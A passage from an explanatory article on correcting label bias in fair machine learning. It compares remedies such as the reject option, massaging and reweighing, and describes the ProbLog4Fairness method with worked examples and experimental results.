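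| Remedy | Effect under label bias, judged on the original labels |
| --- | --- |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Best at moderate and high bias; reduced accuracy at low bias on the school data |
| Reject option, equal true positive rates or average error rates | Usually made models fairer, but kept some of the bias |
| Dropping group membership | Often among the best; reduced accuracy where group B was most of the data |
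| Massaging | Much fairer between groups, with moderate accuracy at best |
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could reduce accuracy at high bias |
| Adjusting outputs for equalised odds | Mixed, and often harmful at low bias |
| Adjusting outputs for calibrated equalised odds | No improvement or some harm |

The remedies tuned to error rates kept some bias because they measured those rates on biased labels. Demographic parity avoids that problem, but massaging also aims at parity and did worse than the reject option. The three-band example suggests one reason. The classifier is least confident when it rejects group B's good files, which it scores at 45.5%. The reject option reverses exactly those rejections and reaches parity, while massaging changes other people's labels.

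A developer who had only biased test labels would have chosen a poor remedy. On the science course, where men were group B and made up 82% of the students, the parity version of the reject option looked poor on the biased labels but was one of the two best remedies on the original labels. Massaging, dropping group membership and adjusting for equalised odds looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original labels.

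The groups' similar pass rates also favoured parity, and the reject option suited the score penalty because the penalty caused many borderline errors. When the fault was self-selection, the parity version of the reject option made the models less fair and much less accurate. Legast and colleagues left out methods that change the training procedure, so their results don't show how loss correction would have compared.

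### Writing the bias as a program

Most of these remedies build in an assumption about the bias. Adriaensen and colleagues' 2025 method, ProbLog4Fairness, lets the developer write that assumption as a short program. A neural network predicts the ideal label, and the program converts the prediction into a probability for the observed label. Training adjusts the network so that this probability better fits the labels in the data. After training, the developer drops the program and uses the network's predictions directly.

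For the hiring example, the program needs one rule, which is that a qualified applicant from group B gets a negative label with probability 0.3. If the network gives a group B applicant a 90% chance of being qualified, the program predicts a 63% chance of a positive label. A negative label counts only partly against this applicant, because under the rule 73% of the negative labels for such applicants are wrong. For group B applicants with a 15% chance of being qualified, only 5% of the negative labels are wrong.

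The method uses the same flip rates as loss correction, but its losses never become negative. It can also describe flips that don't affect a whole group equally. One of Adriaensen and colleagues' examples is a lender who turns down 10% of the creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A similar rule could handle the earlier case where all the recruiters' errors fell on one district, if the developer knew about this pattern.

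On synthetic data, the method performed almost as well as a network trained on ideal labels when given the correct flip rate. It also preserved real differences between groups, whereas the other remedies pushed the gap in positive predictions towards zero.

On the Portuguese dual-label dataset, Adriaensen and colleagues' method predicted students' real results better than massaging, dropping the student's sex or adjusting outputs for parity. Simpler programs did better still, including one that ignored false passes. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest their estimates of how often failing students got a false pass were poor, since only 149 students had failed. The comparison favoured their method, because it received flip rates that the other remedies didn't use.

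They also tried it on photographs of celebrities, where annotators had often disagreed about whether a person's mouth was slightly open. The errors were related to smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones. Training on a cleaned set of labels raised the F1 score by about 10%, and the method achieved part of that gain using the original labels. A program that covered all three attributes did much better than programs that covered only one.
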